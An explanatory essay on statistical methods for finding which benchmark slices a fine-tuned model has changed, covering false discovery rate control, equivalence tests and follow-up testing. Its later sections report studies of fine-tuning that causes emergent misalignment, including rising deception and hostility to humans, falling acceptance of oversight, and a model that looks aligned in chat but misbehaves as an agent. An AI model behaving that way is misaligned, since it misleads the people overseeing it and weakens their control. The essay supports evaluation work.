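Benjamini–Hochberg can exceed its nominal false discovery rate for two-sided normal tests when the tests are correlated, contrary to what statisticians long believed. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, gives a counterexample found by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro, in which the rate exceeds 1.04% at a nominal 1%. A common factor occasionally pushes the test statistics of unchanged cases away from zero while pulling those of changed cases towards it, so a larger share of the rejections are false.

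The known excess over the nominal false discovery rate (FDR) is modest at ordinary levels. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) shows that the worst-case FDR at a nominal 5% is at least 6.3% for two-sided tests and 8.1% for one-sided ones. *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (Wei, 2026) proves a much higher upper bound of 41% for two-sided tests, slightly better than the 45% implied by the harmonic sum. To guarantee 5% using Wei's bound, an evaluator would have to run the procedure at 0.32%, which is stricter than the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. Wei's bound permits a less strict level than that correction only above about 3 million slices.

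A bigger practical problem is that the false discovery rate averages over many hypothetical audits, including those that name no slices and so count as having no false alarms. A procedure that names nothing half the time and produces lists that are 20% wrong the other half has a false discovery rate of 10%. *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Controlling the False Discovery Exceedance* (2021) uses a similar case to argue that controlling the average error rate is too weak for an experiment performed once.

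Correlation makes the actual share of false alarms vary more. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, built 1,000 data sets with noise from real liver samples and artificial changes in 10% of the genes. At a nominal 10%, the share of false alarms averaged 8%, with a standard deviation of 13 points. In the worst fifth of the data sets it averaged 27%. On real leukaemia data the procedure named 1,579 genes at the same level, and Sun estimates that 54% of them were false alarms. Correlated noise had apparently made small p-values among the unchanged genes in that data set 6.6 times as common as they should be. *FDR control with adaptive procedures and FDR monotonicity* (2009) calls control of the mean "almost irrelevant" under dependence, because the distribution is so lopsided.

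Sun's theory assumes that the procedure selects a sizeable fraction of all the tests, so it doesn't cover a list of ten slices out of 5,000. Correlation matters less at the strict cut-offs used for such short lists, but just two false alarms make a third of a six-slice list wrong. Under Wei's results, the chance that at least half of the list is false is at most 27% for two-sided normal tests at a nominal 5%, whatever the correlation. Some other methods bound the actual share of false alarms with high probability, but in the simulations of *Simultaneous high-probability bounds on the false discovery proportion* (2018), all the bounds tested failed once the correlation was strong enough.

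The evaluator can check the list more directly by randomly swapping the two models' labels by cluster and counting how many slices pass the original cut-off in each shuffle. If the real list names ten slices and one shuffle in twenty produces six or more, the evaluator should report that with the list.

### Slices with too few flips

Benjamini and Yekutieli prove that Benjamini–Hochberg remains valid for independent p-values that can take only certain values. It becomes conservative, however. With continuous p-values, a cut-off of 0.0002 would wrongly flag about one of the 4,990 unchanged slices. With coin-toss p-values and flip counts that vary around ten, it wrongly flags about 0.05 on average. In a list of ten damaged slices at the nominal 10% level, only about 0.5% are therefore expected to be false.

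Most unchanged slices have too few flips to reach the cut-off, but they still count towards *N* and make the cut-off stricter. If the evaluator first drops every slice with fewer than 18 flips, the minimum for passing Bonferroni, about 50 unchanged slices remain, plus the ten damaged ones. The tenth Benjamini–Hochberg threshold then rises from 0.0001 to 0.008 and the Bonferroni cut-off rises to 0.0008, so both procedures identify all ten damaged slices.

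This filter doesn't bias the test, because the split in an unchanged slice is still a series of fair coin tosses once the number of flips is known. The evaluator may look at the flip counts to choose the minimum, but not at which flips were losses. Filtering on the p-values themselves would bias it badly. If each unchanged slice has ten flips, about 110 of them have a p-value below 5%. If the evaluator kept only slices below 5% and then ran Benjamini–Hochberg on those, it would name them all as changed, over 90% of them wrongly.

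The gain from filtering is unusually large in this example because every unchanged slice has the same flip rate and damage almost triples it. Real flip rates vary, and Kübler and colleagues saw far more flips on competition maths than on other benchmarks, even when rerunning the same model. A minimum of 18 flips could keep many undamaged maths slices and discard a slice with 12 losses and no gains. It would also favour slices where questions about the same passage flip together, and the coin-toss p-value is too small for those slices.

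Wang and Ramdas give a rule that permits any filter, even one based on the results. If *S* of the *N* slices remain, the evaluator runs the e-value procedure on them at level *qS*/*N*. The required e-values don't change, so filtering gains no power. The rule is useful when the evaluator wants to drop slices for reasons that are hard to write down in advance.

### Hierarchies and overlapping slices

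Slices often belong to larger categories, so an evaluator might test 100 subjects before looking at the 50 slices inside each. This helps more when the damaged slices share a subject. If all ten do, that subject's pooled net loss is 200 items among 680 flips, or 7.7 standard errors. If a subject contains only one damaged slice, its net loss is 20 items among about 518 flips, or 0.9 standard errors, and the evaluator would not go on to test its slices.

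Another option is to correct each subject separately. Benjamini and Yekutieli illustrate the effect with a study of lead exposure in children, which measured 35 outcomes in three groups. A family-wise method found six effects with separate corrections and only two with a joint one, while Benjamini–Hochberg found nine either way. They note that control within each group carries over to the whole if the groups are large and all contain some real effects. Sparse differences violate the second condition, since at least 90 of the 100 subjects contain no changed slice. Each of those subjects has up to a 5% chance of producing a list that is entirely false.

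The e-value procedure can handle a hierarchy directly. The evaluator first specifies which lists are allowed, for example only those that include a slice's subject whenever they include the slice. The evaluator then looks for an allowed list of size *R* in which every e-value is at least *N*/(*qR*), where *N* counts both slices and subjects. A subject's e-value can be the average of its slices' e-values.

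Overlapping slices cause a different problem, since one fault can appear under several names. If fine-tuning breaks 20 questions that belong to the chemistry, medicine and drug dosage slices, the list may have three entries for one change. The duplicates can also let more false alarms onto the list. Suppose each of the ten damaged slices appears under three tags, and there are still 5,000 slices in total. At the 5% level, Benjamini–Hochberg then compares 30 p-values of 0.00018 with a threshold of 0.0003 and names all 30 slices. It also allows one or two false alarms, which is a small share of 30 entries but a larger share of ten distinct faults.

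To find duplicates, the evaluator can retest each named slice without the items it shares with a stronger one. If chemistry has 24 losses and 4 gains, but only 5 losses and 3 gains outside medicine, the chemistry entry adds little evidence of a separate change. These retests are best treated as descriptions of the list, because the evaluator already used the same items to create it. Pope and colleagues automatically merge findings whose scores on a shared set of responses are highly correlated.

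### Confirming candidates on fresh items

The evaluator can reduce most of these difficulties by treating the first list as candidates and testing them again on new items. In the running example, the evaluator could take the 50 slices with the smallest p-values, which would include nearly all the damaged ones. The second test uses only the new items and corrects for 50 slices instead of 5,000, so the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.001.

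The test detects a damaged slice about 72% of the time with 100 new items per candidate, and almost always with 200. Using 200 per candidate requires 10,000 new items, or 2% of the original benchmark. By comparison, applying Benjamini–Hochberg to the original 500,000 items would identify about four slices on average. The evaluator can choose the candidates by any method, including intuition, because the new items are not used to choose them.

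Splitting the existing items in half is a poor substitute here. A damaged slice would typically have 12 losses and 2 gains in the second half, which gives a p-value of 0.013. Splitting works better when data are plentiful. Pope and colleagues use it to propose differences on some prompts and test them on others with Benjamini–Hochberg, keeping all the responses to a prompt on the same side of the split. For the same reason, a new question about an old passage doesn't count as a fresh item. New items should also come from the same source as the old ones, since imitations of the failed items would test a narrower skill.

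The second stage also corrects the size of the reported drop. A slice gets onto the first list partly through a real change and partly through bad luck, so the measured drops on that list are too large on average. The damaged slices have a true drop of 20 points, but those that pass Bonferroni show an average drop of about 26. Smaller changes are exaggerated more. With 100 items, no slice can pass Bonferroni with a measured change of less than 18 points, so a slice with a true drop of 10 points can pass only if its measured drop is at least 80% too large.

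The new items give an unbiased estimate for every candidate, as long as the evaluator reports all 50. If the evaluator reports only those that pass the second test, the estimates are again somewhat exaggerated, though very little when nearly every real change passes. Without new items, the evaluator can at least widen the intervals. If ten of 5,000 slices are named, a standard correction replaces each 95% interval with a 99.99% interval, which is about twice as wide.

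### Showing that a slice has not changed

To show that a slice's true change is smaller than a margin δ, the evaluator runs an equivalence test, which consists of two one-sided tests, one against a drop of at least δ and one against a gain of at least δ. Both must reject at the 5% level. With enough flips, this amounts to checking that

|measured change| + 1.645 × standard error < δ.

With a flip rate of 10% and a margin of 5 points, a slice whose flips balance exactly passes with 109 items. Exact balance is rare, so an unchanged slice needs about 340 items to pass 80% of the time. With only 100 items, it would pass that often only if the margin were at least about 9 points.

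The Benjamini–Hochberg correction makes it much harder to find ten changed slices, but it has little effect when the evaluator wants to list the slices that stayed within the margin. Nearly all slices belong on that list, so the threshold stays close to the nominal level. With 4,000 of 5,000 slices on the list, the threshold is 4%, compared with a nominal 5%.

Claiming that every slice stayed within the margin requires no correction for multiple testing. If the claim is false, at least one slice lies outside the margin, and that slice has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test, so the chance of wrongly making the claim is also at most 5%. However, all 5,000 slices must pass. Even if nothing has changed, each slice needs about 1,300 items to give an 80% chance that they all pass.

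The formula fails when there are very few flips. A slice with no flips has a standard error of zero, so it would pass at any margin. But 100 items without a flip are compatible with a true flip rate of up to about 3%, and all of those flips could be losses. The smallest margin such a slice can support is therefore about 3 points.

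## How many slices fine-tuning changes

The running example assumes that fine-tuning damages ten of 5,000 slices. If real training usually shifts hundreds of slices a little, a test that uses only the largest difference is a poor choice. The relevant experiments use between three and 200 categories, so they can show that changes are common but can't confirm that only 0.2% of slices change. The number of changes they detect also depends on sample size, because larger samples can detect smaller changes.

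### Differences in free text

Pope and colleagues compare what two models write instead of how many answers they get right. Their unit is a context, a group of related prompts that corresponds to a slice. One prompt set, Persona, has 135 contexts, each with 1,000 statements about one trait or belief, and asks the model whether it would say them. BOLD consists of sentence openings from Wikipedia for the model to finish, which the researchers clustered into 50 contexts. TruthfulQA supplies 15 more. Every context goes through the same steps:

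1. Both models answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings.
2. A language model reads 20 responses from each and writes one hypothesis about how they differ.
3. A second language model sees the hypothesis and one response to a held-out prompt, without knowing which model wrote it. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the description of the original model.
4. A rank test checks whether the original model's responses tend to score higher. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% then decides which hypotheses count as validated.

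The AUC measures the strength of a difference as the probability that a random response from the original model scores higher than a random one from the modified model. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Change to the model | Persona, of 135 | BOLD, of 50 | TruthfulQA, of 15 | Responses judged per context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25 | 13 | 120 |
| Ten factual edits | 41 | 37 | 13 | 200 |
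| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 | 400 |

The counts are averages over three runs. Distillation, which trained Llama 3.1 8B on a stronger model's written reasoning, clearly produced dense changes. It changed 80% of the Persona contexts, with the fewest judgments.

Surprisingly, replacing ten facts in Llama 3 8B by directly editing its weights changed more contexts on BOLD than distillation did. One edit made the model place the death of Abel Seyler in Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model often described entertainers as political figures with links to Albania or the Soviet Union.

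Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B to unlearn Harry Potter produced no detectable changes on Persona. On BOLD, the fine-tuned model left more sentences unfinished and got more facts wrong, but the differences were mild, with an average AUC of 0.59. Persona could still contain a few undetected changes of this size. With 400 judgments, a single changed context among 135 needs an AUC of about 0.60 to pass the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, while on BOLD, where ten contexts passed together, 0.57 was enough. The correction therefore exaggerates the difference between sparse and dense changes.

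The number of changed slices also depends on what the evaluator measures. Evaluators usually score Persona by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the model's next token. On that measure, the edits moved the 135 categories by only 0.015 on average. In the neuroticism category, the probability of agreement fell by only half a percentage point, even though the edited model had switched from personal stories to diagnoses and rating scales (an AUC of 0.73).

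The number of validated hypotheses also depends on the judge, the model that scores the responses, and evidently much more so for small changes than for large ones. When Pope and colleagues replaced the judge, the average number per prompt set fell from 29 to 14 or 17 for the edits but stayed between 45 and 53 for distillation.

The 108 changed contexts represent fewer than 108 separate changes. A hypothesis from one context usually works on the others too. For distillation on Persona, the average AUC fell only from 0.74 to 0.69 when hypotheses were applied to other contexts. Many of these contexts probably reflect a single habit of reasoning step by step.

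One narrow change to a model's instructions can alter its answers in nearly every context. In one experiment, researchers took two copies of the same Gemini model and instructed one to answer like someone with a particular trait, such as narcissism or an interest in art. They then compared the copies in 35 contexts about other traits. On average, 34.6 of the 35 produced a validated difference, although only 65% identified the trait. The experiment used a prompt rather than fine-tuning.

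### Testing whole output distributions

Pope and colleagues' method is a restricted version of a classifier two-sample test. In the general form, a researcher trains a classifier to predict which model wrote each response, and concludes that the models differ if its predictions on held-out responses are more accurate than chance. The null hypothesis is that both models produce the same distribution of text, which is much stricter than equal accuracy. The test can find a difference between two equally accurate models because one of them uses more bullet points.

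Exact equality is even less likely here than for accuracy, so the number of flagged slices would mostly reflect the number of responses unless the test includes a margin. An evaluator could, for example, count only contexts with an AUC above 0.65. That would probably remove far more of the edits' 41 Persona contexts, which average 0.63, than of distillation's 108, which average 0.74.

The required sample is larger than for a typical benchmark slice, but affordable. Pope and colleagues give a planning formula,

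*N* ≈ (*z*₁₋α + *z*₁₋β)² / (3Δ²),

where *N* is the number of judgments, Δ is the AUC minus 0.5, α is the significance level and 1 − β is the power. Detecting an AUC of 0.62 four times out of five takes about 144 judgments at the 5% level. At the family-wise cut-off for 5,000 slices, it takes about 600. At the paper's prices, hypotheses and judgments for 5,000 slices would cost around $700, not counting the responses themselves. The formula assumes independent judgments, which is doubtful for TruthfulQA, where the researchers sampled at least 20 responses to each question.

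This kind of test detects differences but doesn't show whether they are harmful. It seems most useful for finding ideas about what a scored slice should measure.

### The same questions with reasoning on and off

Kaplan measures a few dimensions of behaviour more precisely. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. He compares each model with the same model trained only on correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning in general. He tests self-interest and acceptance of oversight with 30 questions each, in six paraphrases, and computes confidence intervals by resampling whole questions. A third set, of 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse, is too small to detect shifts below 11 to 23 points, depending on the comparison.

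In the preliminary run over seven dimensions, the overall score fell by only 2.6 points (interval −8.2 to +2.4), while self-interest fell by about 18 points and oversight by about 16. With only about 25 prompts per dimension, the run could easily have missed smaller changes in the other five. Kaplan then wrote new questions for the two dimensions that had moved. On these, self-interest fell by 12 points and oversight by about 3, which is within the noise. Estimates are expected to shrink like this when a researcher retests the largest of several noisy changes.

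The table shows the change in the share of well-aligned answers, in percentage points. The second column gives the smallest change the test would detect in 80% of similar comparisons.

| Dimension and setting | Smallest detectable shift | 75% harmful training | 100% harmful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, Qwen, reasoning on | 3.2 | −1.2 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest, Qwen, reasoning off | 8.0 | −30.4 | −42.9 |
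| Self-interest, Llama | 8 to 11 | −18.6 | −30.6 |
| Oversight, Qwen, reasoning on | 5.7 | +0.3 | −2.7 |
| Oversight, Qwen, reasoning off | 8.7 | −10.1 | −17.2 |

Unlike Llama, Qwen can reason in writing before it answers. At 75% harmful training, Qwen with reasoning on scores within 3 points of the reference on self-interest. With reasoning off, the same weights show a 30-point drop. In a separate run, just the first 256 tokens of reasoning cut a 21-point drop to 5 points. Two evaluators using identical questions but different reasoning settings could therefore disagree about whether the slice had changed.

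Whether the change looks sparse also depends on whether reasoning is on. On a seven-point scale, training Qwen on entirely harmful advice lowered its scores for self-interest, oversight and refusals by 2.3, 0.9 and 3.1 with reasoning off, which looks like broad damage. With reasoning on, the same weights showed drops of 0.6, 0.05 and 0.2, so the damage appears mainly in self-interest.

An evaluator should therefore treat "self-interest, reasoning on" and "self-interest, reasoning off" as two slices. This reduces statistical power only slightly, because going from 5,000 tests to 10,000 raises the Bonferroni cut-off from 4.42 to 4.56 standard errors, but it doubles the number of answers to generate and score.

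### Ordinary fine-tuning

Benign training can also weaken safety behaviour, though it appears to affect fewer slices. In Kaplan's study, training on correct medical advice alone lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points for Llama and 31 points for Qwen with reasoning off, compared with the unmodified models. Neither became detectably more self-interested. These comparisons were not planned in advance, but the drops are large.

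Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied a much broader sample in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They took 213 public fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B from Hugging Face. Each version and its base model answered 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, and a judge scored their willingness to help from 1 to 5.

On average, the fine-tuned models became riskier in many categories. For Qwen, the shifts were relatively large for disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. Both families became safer on copyright on average. In many categories, the spread between fine-tuned models was larger than the average shift, so two fine-tuned versions of the same base model can change in opposite directions.

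Yoshida and colleagues label each combination of model and category as safer, riskier or largely unchanged. Judging by the accuracy of a baseline that always predicts the most common label, 44% to 65% of combinations are largely unchanged, depending on the test split, so the other 35% to 56% moved by more than the paper's threshold. If a similar share of 5,000 slices changed, that would be about 1,800 to 2,800 slices.

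That projection is probably too high for a typical fine-tuned model. The labels come from thresholds on the average score rather than significance tests, and some categories have only 20 to 35 prompts, so chance alone could shift their averages. The collection is also unusual because it includes models trained specifically to refuse harmful requests, at least two trained to talk like pirates, and long series of checkpoints from single training runs.

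### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour after narrow training. In the best-known case, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code started giving violent advice when asked unrelated questions. The phenomenon is a useful test case because one might expect narrow training data to produce a narrow change.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets known to cause the effect. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour before and after, with about 400 test items for each, and excluded items from the same domain as the training data. They report each shift as a share of the room left for the model to get worse,

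Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The table gives averages over the 13 data sets for four of the models.

| Behaviour | Ministral-3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sycophancy | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Deception | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Dangerous content | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
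| Hostility to humans | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Abusive content | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Discrimination | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In six of the eight models, all eight behaviours got worse on average, although sycophancy barely changed in one of them. The change in these six models is dense. In Gemma-4-31B it looks sparse, with one large shift and several tiny ones. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, perhaps because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

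Gemma's result should be read with some caution. The unmodified model already gave deceptive answers to 70% of the relevant items, so a shift of 0.43 is a rise of only about 13 percentage points. Deception is also one of the behaviours the automated judges measured least reliably. Their agreement with human labels was 0.44 and 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The behaviours mostly move in the same direction but not by the same amount. Earlier studies usually report one misalignment rate from eight open-ended questions. Across the 104 fine-tuned models, that rate correlates at 0.84 with the average shift but leaves 40% of the variation in the individual behaviours unexplained. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differ by more than 0.20 in at least one behaviour. The eight models trained on insecure code had an average rate of zero on the eight questions, although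 discrimination had shifted by an average of 0.18.

Domingues and colleagues also trained matched models on the same prompts with good answers. Of the four behaviours with published comparisons, three (hallucination, sycophancy and discrimination) changed by at most 0.03, and deception improved by 0.11. The broad change therefore seems to come from the harmful content rather than from narrow training itself. However, each combination of model and data set had only one training run, so the error bars don't include variation between runs.

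Capabilities followed a different pattern. Training on wrong maths answers lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 22.6 points, while scores on a science exam and an instruction-following test stayed within a point, as one might expect. Training on incorrect legal advice caused losses where few evaluators would have thought to look, lowering the science score by 10.6 points and the maths score by 5.6.

Misbehaviours may rise together because they share an internal cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that four unrelated training domains share a small set of internal directions that the model has before fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

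A shared cause can affect some questions more than others. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes emergent misalignment as broad but uneven across evaluation questions. It reports that the model's activations on the evaluation prompts before fine-tuning could predict detailed alignment scores afterward. If this works on larger benchmarks, an evaluator could choose the most vulnerable slices in advance and correct for fewer tests.

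### What this means for the choice of test

When training includes harmful content, an evaluator can expect many safety slices to get worse together. The best test is then a plain average over those slices, because averaging over the whole benchmark would dilute the change.

Suppose 100 of the 5,000 slices concern safety and each of these gets 5 points worse, with the usual flip rate of 10%. If slices are independent, the tests compare as follows.

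| Test | Size of the signal | Approximate power at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the 100 safety slices | 16 standard errors | almost 100% |
| Sum of squares over all slices | 2.5 standard deviations | 80% |
| Average over all slices | 2.2 standard errors | 60% |
| Bonferroni | 1.6 standard errors per slice | 25% at most |

The evaluator has to define the safety group before seeing the results. If only one behaviour in the group changes much, as with Gemma-4-31B, separate averages for each behaviour are safer than a single average for the whole group.

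Reasoning distillation also changes many slices, but not all in the same direction. In the experiment by Pope and colleagues, the distilled model stayed on topic more often and rejected harmful ideas more consistently than the original. A sum-type test therefore suits this kind of training better than an overall average. It also suits the mixed collection of public fine-tuned models, where some categories got safer and others riskier.

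Unlearning is the most likely of these cases to produce a sparse change, yet even there about 11 of the 200 contexts changed, or 5%. That is roughly nine times the share at which the sum-type test starts to match the largest-difference test in the running example. None of these experiments shows a change as sparse as 0.2%.

These studies don't rule out a sparse change, because averages over broad categories can hide large losses in a few slices. If one of 50 slices in a category drops by 20 points, the category average drops by only 0.4 points, which none of these studies could detect. Large losses in a few narrow skills could also occur alongside small shifts in many others. An evaluator who doesn't know which pattern to expect can run a sum-type and a maximum-type test together, which loses little power.

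### Slices that nobody wrote

These counts apply only to the prompts the researchers chose. If Pope and colleagues had used only Persona, they would have found no side effects of unlearning in any of 135 contexts. The side effects appeared when the model completed sentences about people and institutions, and none of the validated hypotheses mentions Harry Potter.

More slices of the same kind would not have solved this, because an evaluator who split Persona into 5,000 finer slices would still have no factual completions to test. Kaplan describes a similar gap between formats in an earlier experiment, where further safety training made a misaligned model look aligned in chat, but it still misbehaved as an agent. A benchmark with only chat questions would have missed this misbehavior at any sample size.

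Some prompts reveal more than others. In the experiment with instructed traits, statements about wanting a large following identified 95% of the other traits, while statements about political conservatism identified 41%. Some of the most revealing prompts were about traits that the model did not readily adopt. Statements against LGBTQ rights identified 87% of the other traits, but when the model was instructed to hold that view, only 10% of the other contexts revealed it. An evaluator can use such results to choose varied prompts, but the results come from known traits, and no test can detect a change that none of the chosen prompts brings out.
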